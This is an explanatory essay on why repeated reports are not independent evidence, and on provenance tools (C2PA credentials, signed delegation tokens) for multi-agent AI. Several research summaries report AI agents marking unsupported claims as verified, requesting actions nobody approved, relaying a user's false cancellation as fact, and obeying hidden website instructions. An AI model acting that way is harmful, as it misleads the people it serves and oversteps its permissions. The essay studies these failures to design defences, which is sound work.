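Suppose three accounts, including Hall Finder, tell Nadia that the library hall is free on Saturday. Such a report is four times as likely when the hall is free as when it isn't, so a single report multiplies the odds that the hall is free by 4. If all three accounts checked with the library separately and their mistakes are unrelated, their reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If only Hall Finder checked and the other two copied it, the copies add no evidence, and the odds rise only by a factor of 4.

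If Nadia began by thinking the hall had a 20% chance of being free, three independent reports would raise that to 94%, but one report and two copies of it would raise it only to 50%. She might reasonably pay a £200 deposit at 94%, but not at 50%. Even a perfect sybil defence wouldn't help her, because all three accounts could be honest and belong to different people. She needs to count evidence roots instead of accounts. An evidence root is the original observation or record on which a claim rests, however many accounts repeat it.

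Agreement can mislead even when every agent has its own evidence. Suppose a hundred agents decide one after another whether to recommend a hall. Each has a private clue that is right 80% of the time, and can see what earlier agents decided but not their clues. If the first two recommend the hall, their clues together favour it by 16 to 1. A third agent with an unfavourable clue divides those odds by 4, leaving 4 to 1 in favour, so it sensibly recommends the hall too. Every later agent does the same regardless of its own clue, so the hundred recommendations contain evidence from only two clues.

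This is an informational cascade. If the agents start from even odds and follow their own clue when the evidence is tied, one cascade in 17 settles on the wrong answer, whereas a majority of a hundred independent clues would almost never be wrong. Boots notes that such agreement can be rational, citing the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, who described cascades in 1992. Each follower reasons correctly, but it is a mistake to count the followers as separate evidence.

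### Do models discount copies?

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether language models make this mistake. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, together with news reports from invented outlets. Because the people were invented, the models had only the reports to go on. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

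| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. The number of outlets also affected their answers. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled copies better, and its rise from 64% to 76% could be chance. But it accepted every false claim that three outlets worded differently, and an AI assistant can reword a report with almost no effort.

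None of these models is recent, but a stronger reviewer may not solve the problem. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted rumours more than half the time, both when the group took a majority vote and when a judge who could read the original material reviewed the agents' conclusions.

Software can catch some copies before a model sees them. Metales and colleagues compared the wording of 200,000 news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Their detector also caught 92% of reprints with the agency credit and some of the text removed, but none of 600 rewrites by three language models. A second method checked whether a report named any new people, places or organisations. It told these rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but recognised only 17% of real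 articles that drew on the same source.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method can always estimate correctly how likely a claim is to be true from the reports alone. Suppose two reports agree on a claim that initially had even odds, and each source is right 70% of the time. The claim has a 70% chance of being true if the second report is a copy of the first, but an 84.5% chance if the two are independent. The reports could read the same in both cases, so the method would have to give the same estimate for both, and it would be off by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them.

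### When counting each source once goes wrong

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested an obvious remedy, telling a model to count each source only once, on newer models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In each case, two sources issued three reports apiece about a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly errors were correlated among reports from the same source. They told the models how the reports depended on one another and calculated the exact probability a correct reasoner would give.

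Counting a source's three reports once is correct when they are copies. But reports can also share a source label and have unrelated mistakes, as if three librarians had each checked the calendar. If three such reports agree, they should raise a probability from 50% to 86.5%, but counting them once raises it only to 65%. Opus and Sol followed the instruction to count the reports once in all 744 cases with unrelated mistakes, which raised their average squared error by 0.044. The rule itself produces almost exactly that much error, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the mistakes were unrelated and better when the reports were copies.

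The best models can therefore weigh related reports well when someone tells them how the reports are related, but Nadia's assistant would rarely have that information.

Many real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose several agents read the same document. Their reports share any error in the document, but each agent may also misread it in its own way. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports, Bara shows that in a simple statistical model m reports are worth

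m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. When ρ is 0, every report counts in full. When ρ is 1, they count as one report between them.

Bara measured these errors by having a small Claude model estimate fictional companies' revenue from short memos. Errors in the memos alone gave a ρ of 0.33, which would make 32 reports worth about 2.8 independent ones. But all the agents ran on the same model and tended to misread a memo in the same way. Including these shared misreadings raised ρ to about 0.81, so the 32 reports were worth only 1.2 independent ones.

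A program that treated such reports as independent became badly overconfident. Its 95% ranges contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. With 16 reports, they contained it 40% of the time when all the reports came from one memo and 93% when each came from a different memo. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents with the same model, document collection or tool may provide much less independent information than one would expect from three messages. If Nadia, Ruth and Omar all use the same assistant to read the library's website, their reports amount to something close to one opinion.

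### Twelve agents and one misleading source

Most of these experiments gave models a fixed set of reports. Boots instead built a network of twelve cooperating agents, with three each of researchers, verifiers, publishers and coordinators, all running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The agents prepared briefs on fictional events (date, place and capacity) or resources (item, place and quantity). A separate program kept the true records and tracked who could approve what. Many of the study's 1,080 research units continue from the same starting point, so they are not all independent trials.

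In one test, a coordinator saw three reports of the same unsupported claim, along with their provenance (the record of where they came from). The coordinator marked the claim as verified in 47 of 60 cases (78.3%) when several publishers had issued the reports, and in 45 of 60 (75.0%) when a single publisher had issued all three. The difference was not statistically significant.

This doesn't show that the agents could resist a false consensus. For events, the coordinator verified the false claim every time in both conditions, so extra publishers could not have raised the rate. For resources, the rate rose from 50% to 56.7%. The coordinator also saw three reports in every condition, so the test didn't measure the effect of going from one report to three, which was large for the small models that Metales and colleagues tested. The high error rate does show that a small model can be given a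 record of provenance and make little use of it.

Boots also compared 30 pairs of networks that differed only in whether agents could publish their reports. Among agents other than the first to receive the misleading material, 132 of 330 (40.0%) either verified something without support or requested an action without permission. The figure was the same with and without publication, probably because agents could still pass errors in private messages. However, 21 of the 90 published reports contained wrong values marked as verified, and others could find these reports later.

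Corrections produced the clearest result. Boots sent all twelve agents a notice that the original source did not establish the claim, along with the records they needed to check it. Some notices also listed the later reports that depended on that source. The plain notice left 52 of 360 decisions invalid (14.4%), while the notice with the list left 29 (8.1%). The agents repaired 16 of 63 faulty reports after the plain notice and 36 after the notice with the list.

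Both kinds of notice reached the same agents, so the improvement must have come from what the notices contained. The list may have helped by showing which reports to reconsider, but the notices with the list were also longer. When Boots added a reminder to check permissions, the list's advantage fell from 6.4 percentage points to 4.4 and was no longer statistically significant. Clearing the agents' conversation history didn't help them recover. They made 57 correct decisions out of 120 after it was cleared, compared with 62 when they kept it.

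The coordinators requested actions that nobody had approved in all 90 cases under each kind of correction notice, even with the reminder about permissions. An external gateway that compared each request with the actual permissions blocked them all. The misleading source may not have caused these requests, because the agents also had trouble with permissions when none of their material was misleading. Either way, the sixth question, whether the sender may ask for the action, needs a check that doesn't depend on an agent's judgement.

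Agents built on more capable models can also act on claims that nobody has checked. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 arrange meetings between professors and students. The models refused direct requests to lie, but a dishonest user could tell his own agent that the other person's existing appointment had been cancelled, and the agent would pass this on as fact. Some of the agents that received the message changed their users' calendars, sometimes after noting that the cancellation was unverified. The researchers ran each version only ten times, too few to show how common the problem is.

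### How claims lose their caveats

Assistants can also make a claim sound more certain as they repeat it. If the library's website lists the hall as "provisionally available", one assistant may shorten this to "available", and the next cannot detect the omission.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measures how certainty changes when models paraphrase medical text repeatedly. After five rounds, the share of versions that sounded more certain than the original was still rising, while the share that sounded less certain had barely changed. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), messages passed through 100 steps between AI agents. The names of people, places and organisations tended to survive, but hedges and quotations disappeared quickly. Asking the last agent to write for a human reader recovered almost none of what had been lost.

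*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) finds that strong models avoided this loss over several steps when instructed to pass a message on faithfully, although a weaker model did not. But faithful copying doesn't remove mistakes. When the researchers planted an error in the weaker model's chains, it survived three steps in 83% to 100% of the chains. Operators also have a financial reason to give routine relaying to cheaper models.

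Strong models do lose caveats when they combine sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) checked the main conclusions of AI-written research reports against the documents they cited. Depending on the set of questions, 45% to 54% of Claude Opus 5.5's conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the evidence justified. The figures were 25% to 27% for GPT Sol 5.6 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A language model did the grading, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But Ruth's assistant wrote her message by summarising, which is closer to combining sources than to faithful copying.

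Losing a caveat can change what an agent does. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied mem0 and LangMem, two products that condense an agent's conversations into facts for later use. In one scenario, someone mentions that Alice has become an administrator. She later loses the role, but the agent never learns this. Both products stored her promotion as a plain fact, with no sign that it might be out of date. An agent relying on these memories wrongly approved 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

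Kwon found that a claim's wording mattered far more than its source. Agents usually accepted a flat statement whether it came with no source, a user's name or a forged official record, but they gave much less weight to "Alice is probably an admin". Labelling a memory "unverified" helped some models and not others. Telling agents to distrust their memory made them refer every decision to someone else, even when the memory was correct. Once the agents could also consult a reliable staff directory, they stopped making wrong approvals and didn't block legitimate requests. The directory gave them a second evidence root, just as phoning the library would give Nadia one.

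### Trust weights and stubborn agents

Agents could also give more weight to colleagues they trust. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), Abedini, Mavali and colleagues describe how beliefs spread in such a group, using a model that sociologists developed for people. In each round, an agent's new belief is

γ × starting belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs].

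Here γ measures how firmly the agent holds to its starting belief, and α measures how slowly it revises its current one. The weights in the average are the agent's trust in each neighbour, and they add up to 1.

Suppose one of six agents is an attacker whose belief never changes. The other five have γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, and trust all their neighbours equally. If all the agents talk to one another, the attacker's belief eventually makes up 56% of the group's average belief, compared with 17% if all six agents counted equally. If all messages pass through one central agent, the attacker's share is 85% when it is that agent and 42% when it is one of the outer agents.

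The attacker gains this influence without adding any evidence. In the fully connected group, each honest agent hears the attacker's view directly and again from neighbours the attacker has already swayed, and the averaging rule counts each repetition as another opinion. If the honest agents cut their trust in the attacker from 0.2 to 0.05, the attacker's share drops from 56% to 32%. Lowering trust wouldn't help against an attacker at the centre, because the outer agents hear from nobody else.

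Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions with six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. They told one agent in each group of six to defend a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question for ten rounds. On questions that the honest agents would have got right without this attacker, an attacker at the centre turned 65% of their answers from right to wrong. As the theory predicted, the share was lower in a fully connected group (33%) and lowest with the attacker on the outside (24%).

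They also tested a defence in which the system's owner regularly asks agents questions with known answers and reduces trust in those that do badly. They report that it works well, even against attackers that adapt to it. But it requires a central authority, and an agent's score on one kind of question may not show how far to trust it on another.

### Borrowing a reputation from another skill

A separate score for each skill seems to solve this last problem. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026), Xia and Wang show that the best agent for phone tasks can differ from the best for payments or music. But most agents have only a short record in any one skill, so a scoring system may also count results from related skills. An agent's score for payments is then a weighted average of its success rate over all its tasks, where each payment has a weight of 1 and each task in a related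 skill has a smaller weight, β.

This works against Nadia if an attacker has completed one calendar task successfully and has never made a payment. If β is 0.1, the attacker's score for payments is

(0.1 × 1) / 0.1 = 1,

which is the highest possible. The weight cancels out, so making it smaller doesn't help. An honest agent that has made 200 payments and got 95% of them right would rank lower.

Xia and Wang measure the damage as the gap in competence between the chosen agents and the best ones available, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attack raised this gap from 0 to 0.94. It also distorted the estimated benefit of separate scores, which fell from +0.19 to −0.06, so an operator might have abandoned a method that worked well when agents were honest.

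The system can refuse to borrow evidence for an agent with no record in the skill it needs, which limits the attack but doesn't stop it. An attacker that fails at one payment and succeeds at 100 calendar tasks still gets a payment score of (0 + 0.1 × 100) / (1 + 0.1 × 100), or about 0.91. Signed records wouldn't expose the attack, because the calendar tasks can be genuine. Borrowing evidence across skills breaks Jøsang's rule that trust for one purpose should not pass to another.

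### Tracing a claim to its root and its dependents

To weigh the three reports about the hall, Nadia needs to know which evidence root each one rests on. Even imperfect information about this is useful. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles, used their detectors to group apparent copies, and gave a model only one report from each group. Without this filter, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the extra reports were copies, 14% when they were rewrites, and 34% when the rewrites added invented details. The filter also reduced the share of true claims phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points.

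Recorded ancestry would be more reliable than guesses based on wording, but it can't establish that two roots are independent. Bara notes that separate sources may share an unrecorded influence, and that people can lie about where their information came from to seem independent. Two colluding accounts could also each invent the same report about the hall without copying the other, which Metales and colleagues call an open problem. An unchecked statement of origin can even do harm, since models in the *Evidence Integration* experiments weighted evidence differently because of a claimed source that nothing in the conversation confirmed. Protocols that record a message's ancestry therefore use signatures so that parts of it can be checked.

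The record should also include what each agent changed. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* recommends noting which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added on its own. With such a record, Nadia could see that the wording on the library's website was "provisionally available" and that Ruth's assistant had left out "provisionally".

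Nadia also needs to be able to trace the record from the root to everything that depends on it. If the library corrects its website, Hall Finder may update its post while Ruth's message stays unchanged in Nadia's inbox. A count of endorsers would stay at three after the correction, but a list of dependents would let the correction reach Ruth's message and the other two reports before Nadia pays.

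## Content Credentials: signed histories for images, video and text

Content Credentials are signed records of where a file came from and what people or programs have done to it since. They could supply part of the history Nadia needs. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard behind them, now in version 2.4. The coalition drew on earlier projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica released the first consumer camera to support the standard in October 2023, and Adobe's editing software and some image generators now attach credentials.

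### Inside a manifest

Each of these records is called a manifest. It contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which program made it and when. One assertion must be a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly make another picture with the same code. The manifest also includes hashes of the assertions. The camera or program that made the manifest then signs it with a secret key, much as David signed Alice's key in PGP.

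To check a picture, Nadia's software would take four steps:

1. Calculate the picture's hash again and compare it with the one in the manifest.
2. Do the same for each assertion.
3. Check the signature with the signer's public key.
4. Check that the signer's certificate, which identifies the owner of the key, traces back to a trust list.

C2PA runs a conformance programme for products that make and check credentials and for authorities that issue certificates. Its trust list replaces an interim one, which stopped accepting new certificates on 1 January 2026, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. Like the seeds in EigenTrust and Advogato, the parties on the list must be trustworthy for the system to work. This trust covers the signers but not the people who use their products. Ten thousand sybils could post pictures from the same image generator, all with valid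 credentials.

The signer is usually a program or device, not the person using it. C2PA leaves personal identity out of the core standard to protect privacy, although people can add it through an extension.

When a program edits a picture or combines several, the new file's manifest lists the earlier files as ingredients. It can also include their manifests, which produces something like a family tree.

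### Following one picture

Suppose Hall Finder's operator asks an image generator for a picture of the library hall set up for a party. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) says the generator should record the time, its own name and version, and a code meaning that an AI model created the picture. The generator can also record the prompt and how closely a person supervised the work. At this point the credential is good evidence that the picture is synthetic.

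The operator opens the picture in an editing program and adds the words "Provisionally free Saturday, £200 deposit". The program makes a second manifest, which lists the original as the parent ingredient, records a human edit and contains a new hash. It can also mark the area that changed. The edited file usually carries the first manifest but not the original picture, so Nadia's software can't recalculate the original's hash. It has to rely on the program's record that the original passed its checks when the operator opened it. This is a short chain of transitive trust, from the trust list to the editing program to the generator's manifest.

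This history may be missing some steps. If the operator had first cropped the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, no manifest would mention the crop. C2PA says that the next program to sign the file implicitly vouches for such changes, but that program may have no way to identify them.

Ruth then takes a screenshot of the picture and posts it. The screenshot is a new file with no manifest, so Nadia has only Ruth's name and can no longer check who made or edited the picture. Uploading the original might not have helped either, because most upload systems remove the manifest.

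Finally, Ruth's assistant reads the post and writes, "The library hall is free on Saturday. The deposit is £200." This message contains none of the picture's pixels, so Ruth could not check it with the image credential even if that credential were intact. The assistant has also dropped the word "provisionally".

### What a valid signature means

A valid credential shows that a named signer made these statements about these bytes. It helps answer the fourth of the six questions, who wrote the item, although the answer may be a program. It doesn't show that the item is true. If the operator had used a signing camera to photograph the real hall empty last year, then captioned the photo "Free this Saturday", the caption could be false even though every signature was valid.

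C2PA is clear about this limit. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer, and that the signer can attach a manifest long after the file was created. But *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticizes advocates and promotional material for sometimes overstating what the technology does.

When a manifest is stored inside the file it describes, its hash can't cover the whole file, because the manifest contains the hash. The calculation has to skip some of the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* argues that checking software can't detect changes to the skipped parts, and that a sound system would also protect any other metadata in the file.

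A missing credential proves nothing by itself, because the file may never have had one or may have lost it along the way. When asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe". Context can make the absence informative. If the library signed every picture on its website, Nadia would have reason to question an unsigned picture that had supposedly just come from there. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that platforms could deter people from removing credentials only by treating unsigned content as suspicious. That would be fair only if nearly all content, including ordinary photographs, had credentials and every host preserved them.

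### A camera that signed a fake

In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Within about a week, a user called Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign pictures it hadn't taken. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he copied a raw image from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6III's memory card. He then used the multiple-exposure feature to combine that image with a black frame, and the camera signed the result as its own photograph.

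PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. He converted the picture to Nikon's raw format and ran it through the multiple-exposure feature, and the signed result passed validation.

The camera had signed a false statement about where the picture came from, though Horshack hadn't broken the encryption or stolen a key. Because the hash matched and the signature was real, checking the signature alone could not have caught the false statement.

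Nikon suspended the service and, as Nikon Rumors reported, told customers it would revoke every certificate it had issued. That was probably necessary, but it also withdrew support from genuine photographs, because the fakes had been signed in the same way. Revocation also works only if checkers act on it, and heise online's *Photo news* reports that other verification sites went on accepting the false images. C2PA's chain of trust is much shorter than those in a trust graph, but one faulty camera model can still undermine trust in everything that depends on its signature.

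### Whether platforms show the label

Credentials help most people only if platforms read them and display the result. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested this first by publishing 516 posts over three weeks, and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated content. In a second audit in March 2026, its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* calls the results "inconsistent and often underwhelming". LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but they also failed to label some of the content.

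These audits checked for labels, so they don't show whether the manifests survived. A platform might keep a manifest and never show it, or read it during the upload and then delete it. Some failures had a simpler cause. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Meta's generator marked its images with an older kind of metadata, while OpenAI's and Google's used C2PA. Instagram recognised some of Meta's images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC, which maintains the older format, concludes that those three platforms weren't checking for it. They could start checking for it without any new technology.

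### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA addresses lost metadata by keeping a copy of the manifest online and providing a way to find it from the content alone. One way is an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that can contain a reference to the stored manifest. Another is a fingerprint, which software calculates from the picture's general appearance and looks up in a database. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint is meant to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Either method might let Nadia recover the two manifests from Ruth's screenshot.

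*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) considers watermarks and signed histories most useful when the watermark can be used to find the fuller signed history. Many watermarks only indicate that a particular company's AI made the item. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to its images because resizing, file conversion and screenshots can destroy metadata. Watermarks can also degrade, and TikTok warns that its detector may then miss AI content, according to EBU Spotlight.

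The two records can also disagree, as when a picture has an AI generator's watermark but its manifest describes it as a photograph. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* cites researchers who see such contradictions as a problem with using both. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* describes them as a useful reason to investigate. That is probably right for a human investigator, but a platform labelling millions of pictures automatically needs a rule for which record to believe.

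Durable records also threaten people who need to stay anonymous. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs C2PA-enabled software. She later wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but its credentials might identify her. If she tried to remove the credentials, a system that restores lost manifests could bring them back. The C2PA specification lets an editor delete sensitive assertions from an ingredient's manifest, but not the list of actions or the hash, and the new manifest must record the deletion. Deleting assertions would help the filmmaker only if she knew the information was there.

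### The duty to mark AI content in the EU

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) that the requirement applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and that older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

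The extra time applied only to machine-readable marking. Since 2 August, organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, have had to label them clearly for readers. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June to help companies comply. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* explains that the code has two parts, one on marking and detection by providers and one on labelling by those who use the systems.

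Williams (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata*, that the French developer Mistral now combines a statistical watermark with signed C2PA metadata where the file format allows it. Marking is on by default in its Vibe app but off in Studio and in the service that developers use to build their own products. If Ruth's assistant ran on that service, its messages would be unmarked unless the developer had turned marking on. Ruth probably has no duty of her own to label a private message.

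### Why text is hardest

Version 2.3 of C2PA, released in January 2026, extended manifests to plain text. Version 2.4 has three ways to attach them, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements these methods. A web page can include or link to the manifest in its code, and a structured document can keep a reference to it in a comment. For ordinary text, the software converts the manifest into invisible characters and adds them at the end.

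These characters can survive copying and pasting, but Ruth would lose them if she copied only the first sentence of a signed post. If she copied the whole post and changed one word, she would also copy the manifest, but the hash would no longer match the text. Nadia could tell that something had changed, but not whether Ruth had corrected a spelling mistake or deleted "provisionally".

Rewording a text removes its manifest. A watermark or fingerprint may still identify a screenshot, because it looks like the original picture, but a paraphrase can replace every word of a claim and keep its meaning. Fingerprints based on wording would then fail too, as the copy detector built by Metales and colleagues did on AI rewrites.

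Statistical watermarks last a little longer. In a simple version, a secret rule divides words into two groups that ordinary text uses equally often, and the model picks words from the first group 60% of the time. An unwatermarked 400-word article would contain about 200 words from the first group, with a standard deviation of 10, so finding 240 would be strong evidence of the watermark. An unwatermarked 25-word message would contain 12.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so finding 15 would be very weak evidence. If a model without a watermark rewrote the watermarked article and kept only a quarter of the original word choices, the count would fall to about 210, which could easily occur by chance.

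If the second model has its own watermark, the rewrite will carry that watermark instead. Nadia might then learn that Ruth's assistant wrote the message, but nothing about Hall Finder.

A text watermark also doesn't show how much the AI contributed. Masnick says that the EU's rules led Anthropic to watermark its models' text, and objects that a label meaning "some AI was used" treats legitimate and deceptive uses alike. Someone who uses AI to correct their English could get the same label as someone who uses it to invent a story. Both labels would be accurate, but readers might distrust the person who only corrected their English.

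The assistant could instead sign its summary and list its sources. C2PA has an ingredient type for material used as input to an AI model, so the summary's manifest could point to Hall Finder's picture. Since Ruth posted a screenshot, a checker would report that the picture's origin was unknown unless a watermark or fingerprint had recovered its manifest. Even with a complete history, the signature would not show that the summary was faithful to the picture, because it would be equally valid if the summary left out "provisionally".

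## Signed delegation records: tracing a message through several agents

Content Credentials travel with files, but AI agents often exchange short texts and rewrite them before passing them on. Three proposals from 2026 would instead require a signature each time a person hands a task to an agent or one agent hands it to another. This sequence of handovers is called a delegation chain, and the person or organisation on whose authority the agents act is the principal.

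In a longer version of the library example, Ruth is organising a street party. She asks her assistant to find a hall for Saturday and publish what it finds for the other organisers, but doesn't allow it to ask anyone for money. The assistant delegates the job to another company's research agent. That agent reads on the library's website that the hall is "provisionally available", writes a report and gives it to Hall Finder to publish. Hall Finder posts, "The library hall is free on Saturday. Pay the £200 deposit today." Nadia's assistant reads the post and has to decide whether to recommend paying.

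### What Nadia's assistant can check today

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol from Google that lets agents from different companies find one another and exchange tasks. Each agent has an Agent Card, a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. In version 1.0, the publisher can sign this card.

A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation explains how to check the signature. The reader's software first puts the card into a standard form, with fixed rules for order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then fetches the signer's public key and checks the signature against it. The signature names the key and the web address where the software can find it, so an impostor could sign a false card and supply the address of its own key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the reader also needs a policy on which signers to accept and what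 to do when a signer revokes a key or card.

Signing is optional. AG2, a toolkit for building agents, signs nothing unless a developer supplies a signer. It also lets an operator change the card for each request and signs the changed version, so two readers can receive different cards from the same agent, both with valid signatures.

If Hall Finder has signed its card with a key that Nadia's assistant accepts, the assistant can confirm who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. That helps establish that Hall Finder is who it claims to be. But the signature covers only the card, so it doesn't show where Hall Finder got its information or who asked it to publish.

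The three operators' logs might show more, but Nadia can't read them, and each operator could edit its own. The entries may not even identify the agent that acted. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that 45.6% of organisations in one industry analysis ran their agents on shared access keys. They also note that OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act on a user's behalf, handles a single delegation well but can't represent a chain of several.

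### A token that starts with a person

The Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) token is a small file meant to travel with a task and show which person authorised it. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes its contents, which in Ruth's case would be:

- a header with the token's number, its issue and expiry times, and a number for the current session
- an identifier for Ruth, and optionally proof that she is human
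- the scope, which contains her request in plain words, how sensitive the data is, and whether agents may use the network or store data
- a chain with an entry for each agent, giving its name and type, the time, and a summary of what it is doing
- the issuer's signature

The scope can also list permitted tools and set a maximum number of agents. The issuer here would be the company behind Ruth's assistant. It signs the header, Ruth's identifier and the scope before any agent starts work. Each agent's entry then gets a signature that covers everything before it:

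σ_n = Sign(σ_0, entry_1, …, entry_(n−1), entry_n)

Here σ_0 is the issuer's first signature, and each earlier entry includes its own signature. If someone changes the research agent's entry, neither its signature nor Hall Finder's will still match.

Each recipient checks the version, the expiry time, the first signature, the numbering of the entries, their signatures, the limit on the number of agents, and the session number. These checks require only the issuer's public key, the session number and the time, so they work without a network connection. Dalugoda estimates that a token with ten entries takes less than 2 milliseconds to check and takes up 4 to 8 kilobytes. These figures don't come from an experiment, but they are plausible, since eleven signature checks at under 0.1 milliseconds each would take about 1.1 milliseconds at most.

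A valid token proves that the issuer recorded Ruth's request and these entries in this order, but not that each agent made its own entry, because version 0.1 signs them all with the issuer's key. If the agents share that key, any of them can forge another's entry. If only the issuer holds the key, agents have to contact it whenever they delegate, although checking the token still works offline. Dalugoda plans to give each agent its own key in the next version.

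Hall Finder can also delete its own entry, which comes last, and the shorter chain will still pass all seven checks. Dalugoda writes that removing an entry makes the check fail, but this is true only if another entry follows it. And because the token doesn't contain a hash of the report, Hall Finder could attach Ruth's genuine token to a post unrelated to her request.

Nadia's assistant would have a more basic problem, because an outsider reading a public post wouldn't know the session number that the issuer and Ruth's agents agreed on in advance. HDP is therefore better suited to agents working on Ruth's task than to people who read the results.

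HDP also records the scope without enforcing it. Suppose the library's website contains hidden instructions telling agents to demand a deposit, and the research agent obeys them. If the agent acts without adding an entry, an auditor may later notice the missing entry, but if it adds a genuine entry with a harmless-sounding summary, the token looks normal.

### Signing the output and both ends of a delegation

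Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, first add the missing link between the record and the content. When an agent releases a text, software run by the deployer, the service that hosts the agent, hashes the text and signs a record. The record contains the hash, the deployer's name, the creation and expiry times, a reference to the agent that delegated the task, the number of steps before this one, and a single-use random number. The agent doesn't hold the signing key or fill in the record, so hidden instructions on a website can't make it forge one.

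Nadia's assistant could then hash Hall Finder's post and compare the result with the record. As with Content Credentials, a match would show only that nobody had altered the post after Hall Finder released it.

Liu and Yu compare three ways to connect these records. The simplest is a signed list, in which each record contains a hash of the one before it. Hall Finder's record would contain a hash of the research agent's record, which would contain a hash of the assistant's.

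A Merkle chain replaces this with a single hash that summarises all the earlier records. Software hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Someone can then prove that a record belongs to the chain without showing the others, but this helps little in checking the whole chain.

A co-signed graph requires two signatures on each delegation between deployers, one from the parent, which hands over the task, and one from the child, which receives it. Both sign the same statement, which includes a hash of the parent's record and every field of the child's.

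The parent's signature matters when a key is stolen. Suppose a thief steals the research agent's key, writes a false report that the library has approved the booking, and names Ruth's assistant as the parent. With a signed list or a Merkle chain, the forgery passes every check, because the thief needs only the stolen key and the assistant's earlier record, which anyone who received it can hash. With a co-signed graph, it fails because the assistant's deployer never signed the delegation.

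Liu and Yu prove that an attacker who has only the child's key must forge the parent's signature or find two records with the same hash to get a co-signed graph to accept an unauthorised link. Neither is feasible. In the other two designs, the attack always works. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker with both keys, and a deployer can still rewrite the records of its own agents.

The keys also have to belong to deployers that someone has approved. If anyone could register, Hall Finder's operator could create several fake companies and have them sign one another's delegations. Every signature would be valid, and Nadia would face the sybil problem again.

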